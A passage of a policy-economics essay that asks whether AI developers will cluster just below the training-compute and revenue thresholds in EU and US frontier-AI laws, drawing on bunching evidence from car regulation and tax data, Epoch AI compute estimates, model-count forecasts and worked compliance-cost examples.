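In Japan, an extra kilogram changed the target only at a step, so makers had a reason to stop exactly at the step. Under the American schedule, every extra square foot lowers the target. If a mile per gallon of compliance is worth $250, for example, each extra square foot is worth about $130 per car to the maker. Makers have much the same incentive to enlarge small cars as large ones, so the whole distribution of sizes shifts and no cluster appears.

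Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, simulated how much vehicles would grow. In their model, competing companies could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or give up some acceleration to save fuel. Science & Enterprise reports that the simulations covered 473 vehicles and that companies made their vehicles larger in 20 of 21 scenarios. The average vehicle sold grew by 1 to 16 square feet, which lowered fuel economy by 1 to 4 miles per gallon. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, summarizes the growth as 2% to 32%. Because the range is so wide, the study is much better evidence that vehicles would grow than of how much they would grow.

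American vehicles did get larger. Ito's article for the University of Chicago noted that light trucks rose from 50% of new vehicles in 2010 to 68% in the 2018 model year. The 2018 Ford Explorer was also about five inches longer and five inches wider than the 2008 model. But these figures don't show how much of the growth the standard caused. Makers said that customers wanted larger vehicles, and no group of American vehicles was exempt from the rule to serve as a comparison. Body length also differs from footprint, because a maker can lengthen a vehicle without moving its wheels. Ito relied mainly on the Japanese evidence to blame the standard, because the steps there made the response visible.

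Regulators chose footprint over weight because a weight-based standard would have given lighter cars a stricter target and so discouraged makers from using lighter materials, according to Resources for the Future, a research institute. They also wanted companies to improve vehicles of every size instead of meeting the standard by selling smaller ones. Some people suspected a political motive, since Detroit's companies were strong in large vehicles.

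Under Ito and Sallee's theory, a size-based standard has little economic purpose once companies can trade credits, as they can in the United States. Kellogg argues in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty* that some adjustment for size always does better than a flat standard when regulators can't predict demand for large vehicles, but that the best amount is probably small compared with existing policy.

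### From a car's weight to training compute

Training compute, like weight, is a proxy for what the law is meant to control. Customers pay for a model's capabilities and regulators worry about them, but the threshold is set in operations. A developer whose planned model would slightly exceed it therefore has a reason to look for a way to reach the same capability with less of the compute that counts toward the threshold.

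AI developers can make late changes to a training run, much as carmakers do to car designs. A dense model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 44 trillion tokens uses 1.056 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the American threshold. With 41 trillion tokens, it uses 0.984 × 10^26 and stays under. The developer would drop about 7% of its data, and if it dropped the least useful text, the model might be almost as good. It could make this change shortly before training, or even during it.

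Developers could also make larger redesigns. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model that uses only a quarter of its parameters on each token takes about a quarter as many operations to train as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, although it would probably be less capable. The developer could recover some of the lost capability with the techniques that Cohere listed, such as cleaner training data.

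If fixed costs matter for AI models as they seem to for cars, developers may have more reason to redesign than most car makers, because they can spread the cost of redesigning one model over a very large number of customers.

The comparison is weaker on cost. A Japanese maker that added 100 kg to a car took on a cost it would otherwise have avoided, because the extra weight brought a lower target. Compute is already expensive, so developers want to use less of it whether or not a law counts it. They have presumably made the cheapest savings already, and many later efficiency gains would have happened anyway. The threshold adds only savings that were not worth making for the money alone.

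Near the line, though, a developer could lose very little by making those savings. Developers normally keep adding compute until a little more would bring in about as much as it costs, so giving up the last few percent loses almost nothing. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, as Ito and Sallee assumed for cars, a developer that cuts 20% loses sixteen times as much as one that cuts 5%. Redesign, like holding back, would then appeal mainly to developers only slightly over the line.

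Car makers also had fewer opportunities to change the reported figure without changing the car. A car's weight is easy to check, and American rules require makers to report all valid fuel-economy tests and average them, so they can't repeat a test and keep only the best result. Training compute has no such test, so a developer that is 5% over the threshold might find it easier to leave out a stage of training that arguably doesn't count than to redesign its model.

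Redesigned models would not necessarily gather at the threshold. A developer that trims its data can stop just below 10^26, like the cars that just reached a tax step, but one that switches to a different kind of model might use only a quarter of the compute it had planned and end up far below the threshold.

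## The view that leading developers will pass the thresholds

A developer has most reason to hold back, change its reported figure or redesign its model if it would otherwise end up slightly over a threshold. The largest AI companies may end up so far over it that none of these is worth the trouble. They would then comply, and the laws would cause little clustering among the companies legislators had in mind.

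### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the reasoning behind this view in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute usually reduces a model's errors, fewer errors usually mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities usually mean more risk, but these relationships are imprecise. They therefore want to use a compute threshold only as a first filter. A developer above it should notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results, rather than the amount of compute, should determine most of what the developer must then do to reduce those risks.

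Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties attached to it should be. If legislators follow this advice, crossing the threshold should be fairly cheap. Heim and Koessler also estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and a tenth of that for 10^25. These figures leave out staff and experiments and assume a low rental price. A company that can pay for the larger run can probably also pay to test the model, while most start-ups and universities never reach the threshold.

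Heim and Koessler also doubt that developers can easily get around a compute threshold. With a given design and training method, less compute produces a less capable model, which is probably less dangerous too. Sara Hooker, whose essay Cohere's primer drew on, warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that more efficient methods arrive gradually as the field advances, and that a developer can't produce them on demand to avoid a rule. This answer is weaker for a developer only slightly over the threshold, which may need only a small efficiency gain to get under it.

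The economics of bunching also supports this view, because only firms that would otherwise be slightly above a threshold bunch below it. How far above depends on the burden of crossing. If the range for AI developers were as wide as the 35% estimated for French firms, it would extend from the American threshold of 10^26 operations to 1.35 × 10^26. A developer planning a run of 4.6 × 10^26 operations would have to cut its compute by 78% to get below the threshold.

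### Where the leading developers stand

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has listed 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, the newest of which are from mid-2025. It found another 22 that it believes used fewer but could not rule out. For each of twelve developers, the table shows the largest model that has a numerical estimate. The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's summary of its main findings, which still describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

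| Developer | Model | Estimated operations | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Approximate |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | Preliminary, still in training |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low precision |
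| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High precision |

Many developers don't publish enough detail to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI inferred some of these figures from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so that model could be on either side of the American threshold.

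By mid-2025, the leading developers were well past the European threshold, but only xAI was clearly past the American one. Among models with compute estimates, the largest from OpenAI, Meta and Google had used between half and two-thirds of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI gave no figure for some newer models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim that the leaders are now far above 10^26 therefore depends on growth since then. According to Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer that used 6.4 × 10^25 operations in early 2025 would be using about 10^27 by the end of 2026.

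Individual companies' training compute has not grown that steadily. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies put much of their compute into experiments and more efficient methods. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

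OpenAI has since published figures on how well its base models predict text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little progress in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a large jump to GPT-6.2. Better methods could explain some of that jump, so the figures don't show how much compute OpenAI used. But they make it less likely that OpenAI's newest models are small.

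It is much clearer that the leading developers pass the revenue threshold of $500 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers. The American laws count the revenue of affiliates, so the last three pass through their parent companies' other business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. Press reports of their revenue usually give a run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, while the laws use gross revenue in the previous calendar year. But the difference between the two measures is small compared with how far both companies are above the threshold. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars. thezvi's *AI #192* reports that Anthropic has also obtained $63 billion of debt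 financing for AI chips, 126 times the revenue threshold.

### How many models will be over each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models over each threshold to the end of 2028. They first projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. To get this rate, they averaged 6.3 from past data and 3.4 from a detailed forecast, which they judged should get three times as much weight. They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

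Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the total, and those in the next tenfold band used about 9%. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model each year would take between 5% and 50% of the total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

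| End of year | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

So far the forecast for 10^25 looks about right. Kumar and Manning's median was 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, and the 33 on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 fall almost halfway between. For 10^26, there were two or three known models by mid-2025, depending on whether Claude Opus 4 is counted, which also fits the forecast. Crowell & Moring counted only a handful in 2026, while the forecast was at least a dozen by the end of that year. Either growth has been slower than expected, or developers have not published enough for outsiders to count their models.

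Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar median of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios gave roughly 10 and 80 models.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This is a weak test because they built the model with data from the same years. Their data also leave out many less prominent models, so the true numbers are probably higher, especially well below the frontier. On the other hand, EU and US rules would not apply to models released only elsewhere, such as in China.

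The forecast also gives a rough idea of how many models could end up in a cluster. The medians imply about 15 new models between 10^26 and 10^27 in 2026. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 2 × 10^26 as between 2 and 4 × 10^26, about two would be less than 35% above the American threshold of 10^26. Models on Epoch AI's list were more concentrated near the bottom, with six of the 23 estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 less than 35% above 10^25. The same concentration would put about four models just above the American threshold. Even if every one of those developers trained a smaller model to avoid the law, only about two to four models would move.

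### What leading developers say and do

Leading developers already do some of what the laws require. Several had published the results of tests for dangerous capabilities by 2024, before any of the three state laws existed. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded outside evaluators. A company that already tests its models and writes up the results has less work to do when a law requires it. But crossing the threshold still adds a burden, because a company can change or drop a voluntary practice whenever it likes, while a legal duty brings deadlines and penalties.

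Some developers have also publicly supported such laws. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists AI laboratories among the supporters of compute thresholds. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before the governor signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's RAISE Act while asking for a federal law. But OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which used the same compute threshold but imposed heavier duties. OpenAI's position seems to have depended more on the duties than on the threshold.

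People who support regulation do not always support a compute threshold. When OpenAI published its pre-training figures, its chief scientist proposed prediction error as a basis for shared safety standards. A researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, said in a personal capacity that this was a better direction than compute alone, because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

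Companies' actual behavior is better evidence, but there is little of it. Between October 2023 and January 2025, President Biden's executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest known models released in 2024 used about 3.8 × 10^25, so no developer seems to have stopped just short of the threshold. In February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order, xAI released Grok-3, which used 4.6 × 10^26. Training on that scale usually takes months, so xAI probably passed 10^26 while the reporting duty still applied. But the order set no penalties of its own, and one company's decision is weak evidence of how others will respond to the laws now in force.

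Leading developers may also have commercial reasons to be seen above a threshold. Inflection gave the compute for Inflection-2 in its launch announcement, and Huawei's team compared the compute behind Pangu Ultra with that of other models. The European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider that contests this has to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which would be awkward to tell customers.

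There is also less reason to expect leading developers to report falsely. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in *Transformer*, says it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it. That seems right for outright lies, but not for the favourable interpretations available to a developer slightly over the threshold.

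### The developers closest to each trigger

The view is much weaker for companies behind the leaders. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list took between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. Two came from Inflection and one each from Huawei, Aramco, Mistral and Zhipu. Several others were just under the 10^25 threshold, including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24. Developers trained these models before the European duties took effect in August 2025, so the estimates show only where these companies' models fell without the duties in force.

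Leading companies also make smaller and more specialised models. Meta trained its video generator, Movie Gen, with slightly less than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI believes OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o4-mini, are probably below that threshold too. Because the European duties apply to each model separately, a company that already complies for its largest model could still have a reason to keep a smaller one under 10^25.

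A fixed threshold also covers new groups of developers as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that has continued, a training run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 would cost a little over $30 million by the end of 2026. In 2024, they considered models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to be at the frontier. Training Grok 4 has since taken fifty times the European threshold of 10^25, so a model at that threshold is now far behind the leaders.

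Heim and Koessler foresaw this and recommended updating thresholds regularly. *Transformer* also assumed that the threshold would rise slowly when it predicted that only a handful of the largest developers would have to comply. The European and American thresholds have not risen. Kumar and Manning calculated that a moving threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend through 2028.

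The developers now closest to 10^25 are probably smaller open-weight laboratories (those that let anyone download their models), national or corporate projects outside the leading group, and makers of video and other specialised models. Some of them may not offer their models in Europe, and the threshold gives those developers no reason to change their plans. Kumar and Manning note that the rules could also persuade developers to keep covered models off a market. A developer that did so would train the model it wanted and would not add to a cluster just below the threshold.

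The developers closest to the 10^26 threshold are probably the stronger followers, such as ByteDance, NVIDIA, Mistral and Zhipu. Their 2024 models in the table used between 1.8 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If their compute had grown fivefold each year, as it has at the frontier, they would have passed 10^26 by now. But a follower that used 2.5 × 10^25 operations in late 2024 and only doubled its compute each year would reach the threshold at the end of 2026. ByteDance and NVIDIA have far more than $500 million in revenue, so crossing the compute threshold would subject them to the full set of American duties at once.

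The revenue trigger matters most to developers that have no large parent company and have trained, or will soon train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. There can't be many of them yet, because few companies can afford such a model on less than $500 million of revenue, but falling computing costs should make such developers more common.

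## What crossing costs an AI developer, and what staying below costs

A developer near a threshold has to weigh the cost of complying against what it would lose by staying below with a smaller model or slower sales. Predictions that some developers will hold back, or that the leaders will cross, depend on which cost is larger for those companies, and there is little data to support either prediction. The few published estimates of compliance cost rest largely on assumptions, and most are for drafts that legislators later changed.

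### What the published estimates count

The most detailed figures for the European duties come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit, was then arguing for stricter rules than those under negotiation. The table shows its estimates for one model.

| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €483,000 | €644,000 |
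| Outside evaluations | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Total as a share of investment in the model | 0.42% | 0.07% |

For internal evaluations, The Future Society assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would work four months on the smaller model and a little over five months on the larger one. Universities and nonprofits did most outside evaluations, so there was no real market price for them, and The Future Society relied on experts and on prices in other regulated industries.

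The estimate covers the duties in a draft from the European Parliament, which, unlike the final Act, did not require providers to report serious incidents. The Future Society also counted only work that companies weren't already doing, and it left out the costs of delay, disclosure and legal exposure. Other assumptions raise the figures, such as allowing for a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first.

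The percentages look small partly because The Future Society divided compliance costs by the total investment in GPT-4, which it put at €457 million. That total included buying the chips and paying half of OpenAI's staff for a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate of $41 million for the GPT-4 training run alone. A compliance cost of about €1 million is 0.2% of the total investment and nearly 3% of the cost of the training run. The second percentage is the better guide to whether a developer would train a slightly smaller model, since the developer would keep its chips and staff either way.

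The only published estimates of the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act seem to come from Will Rinehart, a critic of the bill at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how long a developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The high first-year estimate of 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000 at $101 an hour, a rate that California's economists used for lawyers, or $1.1 million at $395 an hour, a market rate for contract software engineers. These figures rest on language models' guesses about a version of the bill that included regular outside audits, a requirement that New York later dropped. They also leave out the fees that large developers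 must pay to help fund the state's new AI office.

Under President Biden's executive order, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters, but the rule never took effect. According to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), the department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups said this was much too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart notes that federal auditors who reviewed 200 official estimates of this kind in 2018 found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

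California doesn't seem to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The Illinois audit has no public price either. *Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the technology trade group NetChoice, called the duty "undefined and potentially expensive". TechNet, another trade group, similarly complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Late amendments, which drew on requests from Anthropic and others, clarified who may carry out an audit and what it should include.

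*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) helps explain why nobody can price such an audit yet. Auditors and companies negotiate each contract separately, there are few qualified experts, and no detailed set of criteria is generally accepted. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but an auditor of frontier AI has so few possible clients that it could hardly avoid this. These conditions could make the first audits expensive. The nearest published figure is The Future Society's €410,000 for outside evaluations of a model at 10^26. That figure covers tests of one model, whereas Illinois requires a yearly check of a company's compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

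Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised, so developers should be able to use one framework and one set of risk assessments for most of the duties in all three states, rather than paying for each state separately. For a large developer, the estimates and these omissions together suggest a cost between several hundred thousand dollars and several million a year, excluding legal risk.

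### An estimate from companies' own choices

*Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) uses bunching to infer the cost of comparable duties on listed companies in the United States. Several rules for these companies begin when the "public float", the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, exceeds a threshold. The paper studies three such thresholds. From 1992, companies above $25 million had to disclose more about their business and finances. From 2002, companies above $75 million had to hire an outside auditor to check their internal controls. From 2012, newly listed companies above $700 million lost several concessions on reporting and auditing.

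Companies clustered below all three thresholds. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) found, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, an earlier version of the article, that companies did this mainly by borrowing money instead of raising it from shareholders, and that they did not change their operations. The clusters did not exist before each rule began or after it ended, and the economists used the distribution from those years as the counterfactual.

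A company that borrows more than it would like bears a cost, for instance a higher risk of financial trouble. Ewens and his co-authors took a formula for this cost from earlier research and applied it to the marginal buncher, the company for which the extra debt costs as much as the rule. They then used data on audit fees and other compliance spending to extend the result to companies of other sizes.

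Each rule cost companies near the thresholds between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. Together, the three rules cost the median listed company 4.3% of its market value. That estimate falls to 2.3% if nothing prevented companies from avoiding the rules, and it ranges from 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how the results are extended to other companies. These percentages cover the costs for all future years. According to the yearly figures in the 2022 version, the median company spent 0.9% of its operating earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) on the internal control rules.

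For a company worth $700 million, 1.2% to 1.8% is about $8 million to $13 million in total. The method captures more than an estimate of working hours would, because managers who avoid a rule also avoid audit fees, distraction and whatever competitors would learn from the disclosures. Published estimates for AI developers leave out these costs, so the estimates are probably too low. But the percentages can't be applied to AI developers, because financial reporting rules are too different from AI safety duties.

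### A worked example for compute

A similar calculation for AI developers requires a figure for what they lose by training a smaller model. The following illustration uses a simple formula in place of real data on what models earn.

Suppose that a model trained with C operations is worth a × ln(C) to its developer, where a is a constant. The logarithm means that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of value, so each further operation adds less than the one before. Every operation costs p, which gives

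profit = a × ln(C) − p × C.

Profit is highest at C = a/p, because each additional operation brings in more than it costs until the run reaches that size, and less after that. A run of this preferred size costs p × a/p = a.

Let K be the cost of a training run exactly at the threshold, F the compliance cost, and k the preferred run divided by the threshold. A developer with k = 1.2 would like to train a model 20% over the line. Its preferred run costs k times as much as a run at the threshold, so a = k × K. If it trains at the threshold instead, it loses k × K × ln(k) of value and saves K × (k − 1) in training costs. Its net loss is therefore

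K × (k × ln(k) − k + 1),

and it holds back if this is less than F.

To put this into dollars, we need the current cost of training at each threshold. Heim and Koessler's rental estimate for 10^26 operations comes to about $30 million after adjusting for the fall in computing prices since 2024. The estimate for GPT-4 implies a higher figure, around $45 million. That run cost an estimated $41 million for 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or about $20 million per 10^25. The same rate of price decline since 2022 would reduce this to around $4.5 million. Both figures are projections, and a shortage of chips would raise them. The table uses $30 million for 10^26 and $3 million for 10^25.

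| Compliance cost F as a share of K | F at 10^26 | F at 10^25 | Developers hold back from runs of up to | Time to pass through this range if planned compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300,000 | $30,000 | 1.14 times the threshold | 1 month |
| 10% | $3 million | $300,000 | 1.48 times | 3 months |
| 100% | $30 million | $3 million | 2.72 times | 7½ months |

Even a compliance cost of 1% of the training bill makes it worthwhile to cut a run by an eighth, because a developer loses very little by moving slightly away from its preferred size. A developer that wants to train with 1.14 × 10^26 operations but stops at 10^26 gives up about $4.5 million of value and saves $4.2 million on training, so a compliance cost of $300,000 is enough to make the smaller run worthwhile.

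Near the threshold, the net loss is roughly K × (k − 1)²/2, so the range grows with the square root of the compliance cost. If legislators cut that cost from 10% of K to 1%, the top of the range would fall from 48% above the threshold to 14% above it. Light duties therefore make holding back much less harmful to the developer, but they don't make it rare among developers just over the threshold.

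The level of the threshold matters as much as the duties it triggers. The Future Society's estimated compliance cost of €1.4 million is about 5% of the cost of training at 10^26, so developers who would otherwise exceed that threshold by up to a third would stay below it. Its estimate for the European threshold of 10^25 is lower, at about €1 million, but that is around a third of the cost of training there, so the range of developers held back would extend to almost twice the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, training at a fixed threshold costs less, while the price of staff and auditors stays much the same. A compliance cost of $3 million is now 10% of the cost of training at 10^26. If the price of computing halved again, it would be 20%, and the range would extend to 1.7 times the threshold.

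### How growth thins out the cluster

Even a wide range produces few bunchers if developers pass through it quickly. If the compute for a developer's planned run started at the threshold and grew fivefold a year, it would pass the widest range in the table within eight months. A follower whose compute only doubles each year would take about two, seven and 17 months to pass through the three ranges.

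Developers also train large models at intervals, so many will go from below the range to above it without planning a model inside it. Suppose a developer trains one large model a year, each five times the size of the last. If its models are equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that one lands in the range just above the threshold is 8% if compliance costs 1% of K, 24% if it costs 10%, and 62% if it costs 100%.

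Growth also reduces what a developer saves by staying below the threshold. Suppose compliance costs $2 million to set up and $1 million a year after that, and the developer's next model, due in six months, will be far above the threshold in any case. Keeping the current model below the threshold avoids half a year of the annual cost, or $500,000, and delays the $2 million by six months, which is worth another $100,000 at an interest rate of 10%. The total saving is $600,000, or 2% of K at 10^26, which makes staying below worthwhile only for runs that would otherwise use up to about 1.2 times the threshold. Treating the first year's full $3 million as F would put that limit at 1.48 times.

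The result is different for costs that arise with each model, such as evaluations, because a developer that skips them for one model never has to make them up. It is also different for a company that expects to train one large model and then go back to smaller ones. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a developer still has the law's duties for a model that crossed the threshold even if the developer later uses less compute, so this company would avoid several years of duties by staying below the threshold.

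A developer has to weigh these costs early. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that providers should estimate their total compute before starting a large run, and that they may have to notify the European Commission before training ends. A company that discovers halfway through a run that it will cross the threshold can still stop early, but it will already have designed the model for the larger run.

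### A worked example for revenue

The revenue threshold affects far fewer companies in this way. Suppose, again for illustration, that compliance costs a large developer $5 million a year and that the developer keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The $5 million is well above the estimates based on working hours and leaves room for an expensive audit. A company just over $500 million needs another $10 million of revenue to earn back the cost, so the dominated range runs from $500 million to $510 million, up to 2% above the threshold. If the company kept only a fifth of each extra dollar, the range would extend to $525 million.

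A company whose revenue triples every year grows from $500 million to $510 million in about a week. Even at 10% a year, that growth takes only two and a half months. Because revenue is checked against the threshold once a year, the fast-growing company has only about a 2% chance of ever reporting an annual total in this range. It might take in $250 million one year and $750 million the next.

Turning customers away also costs more than one year's profit. If new customers usually stay for three years, a company that refuses $10 million in annual sales loses $15 million in profit to avoid $5 million in compliance costs. Holding back would make sense only if the company expected to end the year less than about $3.3 million over the threshold.

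Delaying a little revenue is much cheaper. A company heading for $502 million could start a few large contracts in January instead of December. If that moved $2 million of revenue into the next year, it would postpone the duties by a year for little more than the interest on the money. The customers might object, and the company would almost certainly cross the threshold the following year. Any cluster just below $500 million would therefore probably consist of companies that had adjusted the timing of a few sales, and it would be a poor measure of the growth they had given up.

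### When a small cut is expensive

The compute example assumes that a model's value rises smoothly with compute. Prediction errors do fall fairly steadily as compute increases, but sales may depend on whether the model can do a particular task or outranks a rival. Suppose a developer planning a run of 1.14 × 10^26 operations would lose contracts worth $10 million to it by stopping at 10^26. Stopping would save only $4.2 million on training, so the developer would be $5.8 million worse off, compared with $300,000 under the smooth formula. It would therefore cross the threshold even if compliance cost $3 million. If customers would notice no improvement from the extra compute, the developer would lose even less by staying below than the formula suggests.

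A developer that makes a training run slightly smaller to stay below a compute threshold loses much only if the saved chips would stand idle. A chip shortage makes a larger run more valuable, but it also makes the chips more valuable for experiments and for serving customers, so the shortage adds little to what the developer loses from a small cut.

Competition probably makes staying below a threshold most costly for companies that sell the best models, because customers who want the best have little use for a slightly weaker one. A company that sells cheap or specialised models depends less on how its models rank. The smooth curve therefore fits such a company better, as does the prediction that small compliance costs can keep it below a threshold.

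### Legal exposure

Paperwork may be the smaller part of the burden of crossing. New York's amended law forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Each promise in a framework can therefore become the basis of a complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident depends on a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so a company may have to report before it understands what happened.

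According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, California also lets employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for whistleblowing and recover their legal fees, and once they have made an initial case, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. Other private parties can't sue to enforce the law.

In Europe the sums are larger. For a company with $2 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is $60 million, or 20 times the cost of a training run at the European threshold. If the company expected a 5% chance of paying the full amount, the expected fine would be $3 million, as much as the run itself and several times The Future Society's estimate of the paperwork. The 5% is an assumption that nobody can yet check against a record of fines, because the Act's enforcement framework has applied only since 2 August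 2026, as Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) notes.

Legal exposure probably explains some of the gap between official estimates of compliance hours and companies' complaints about cost. It also gives even a rich company a reason to stay below the threshold, because the maximum European fine grows with the company's turnover, while the value of one extra model near the threshold may not.

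### Developers that already comply

All of these costs are much lower for a developer that already complies because of another model. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* describes a "safer models" clause in the code that providers can follow to meet their European duties. A developer that has shown its largest model to be safe and applies similar safeguards to two smaller models has very little extra work to do on the smaller ones. In the American states, much of the work applies to the company as a whole, which maintains one framework and pays for one yearly Illinois audit however many models it trains above 10^26. A second model mainly adds another transparency report and its risk assessments.

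Voluntary practices also reduce the extra cost of crossing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study from Oxford, compared each safety and security measure in a draft of the code with the existing commitments and practices of more than a dozen companies.

For a developer that already complies, one more covered model might add as little as $300,000 in costs. At 10^26, that would hold back only runs within 14% of the threshold, and the company might not bother to redesign a model to save so little. At 10^25, where a run costs about $3 million, $300,000 would be 10% of the training bill. A company crossing for the first time has to set up all of its compliance processes at once, and if its revenue is already above $500 million, its first model over 10^26 also triggers the Illinois audit requirement.

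## Whether clustering among AI models could be detected

Garicano and colleagues had tax records for about 2.2 million French firms a year, and Kleven and Waseem had about four million Pakistani tax returns. Someone looking for a cluster of AI models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations has only a few dozen models, and outsiders estimated the training compute for most of them. The response may also be small. Even if every developer slightly over the American threshold had cut its training run to get under it, probably only two to four of the models released in 2026 would have been affected.

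### What outsiders know about training compute

The main public source is Epoch AI's database, which lists more than 3,500 machine learning models going back to 1950. An automated search looks for new releases each week, and staff add others by hand. The database is most complete for prominent models, such as those that set a record on a test, drew more than 1,000 citations or had over a million monthly users. This makes it less useful for studying bunching, because the developers with the most reason to stay below a threshold are those that trail the leaders, and their models attract less attention.

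Many entries also lack a compute figure. When Epoch AI prepared its 2025 forecast, it had figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. The gaps may not be random, because a developer that got below a threshold by counting its compute in a favourable way has a good reason not to publish the details.

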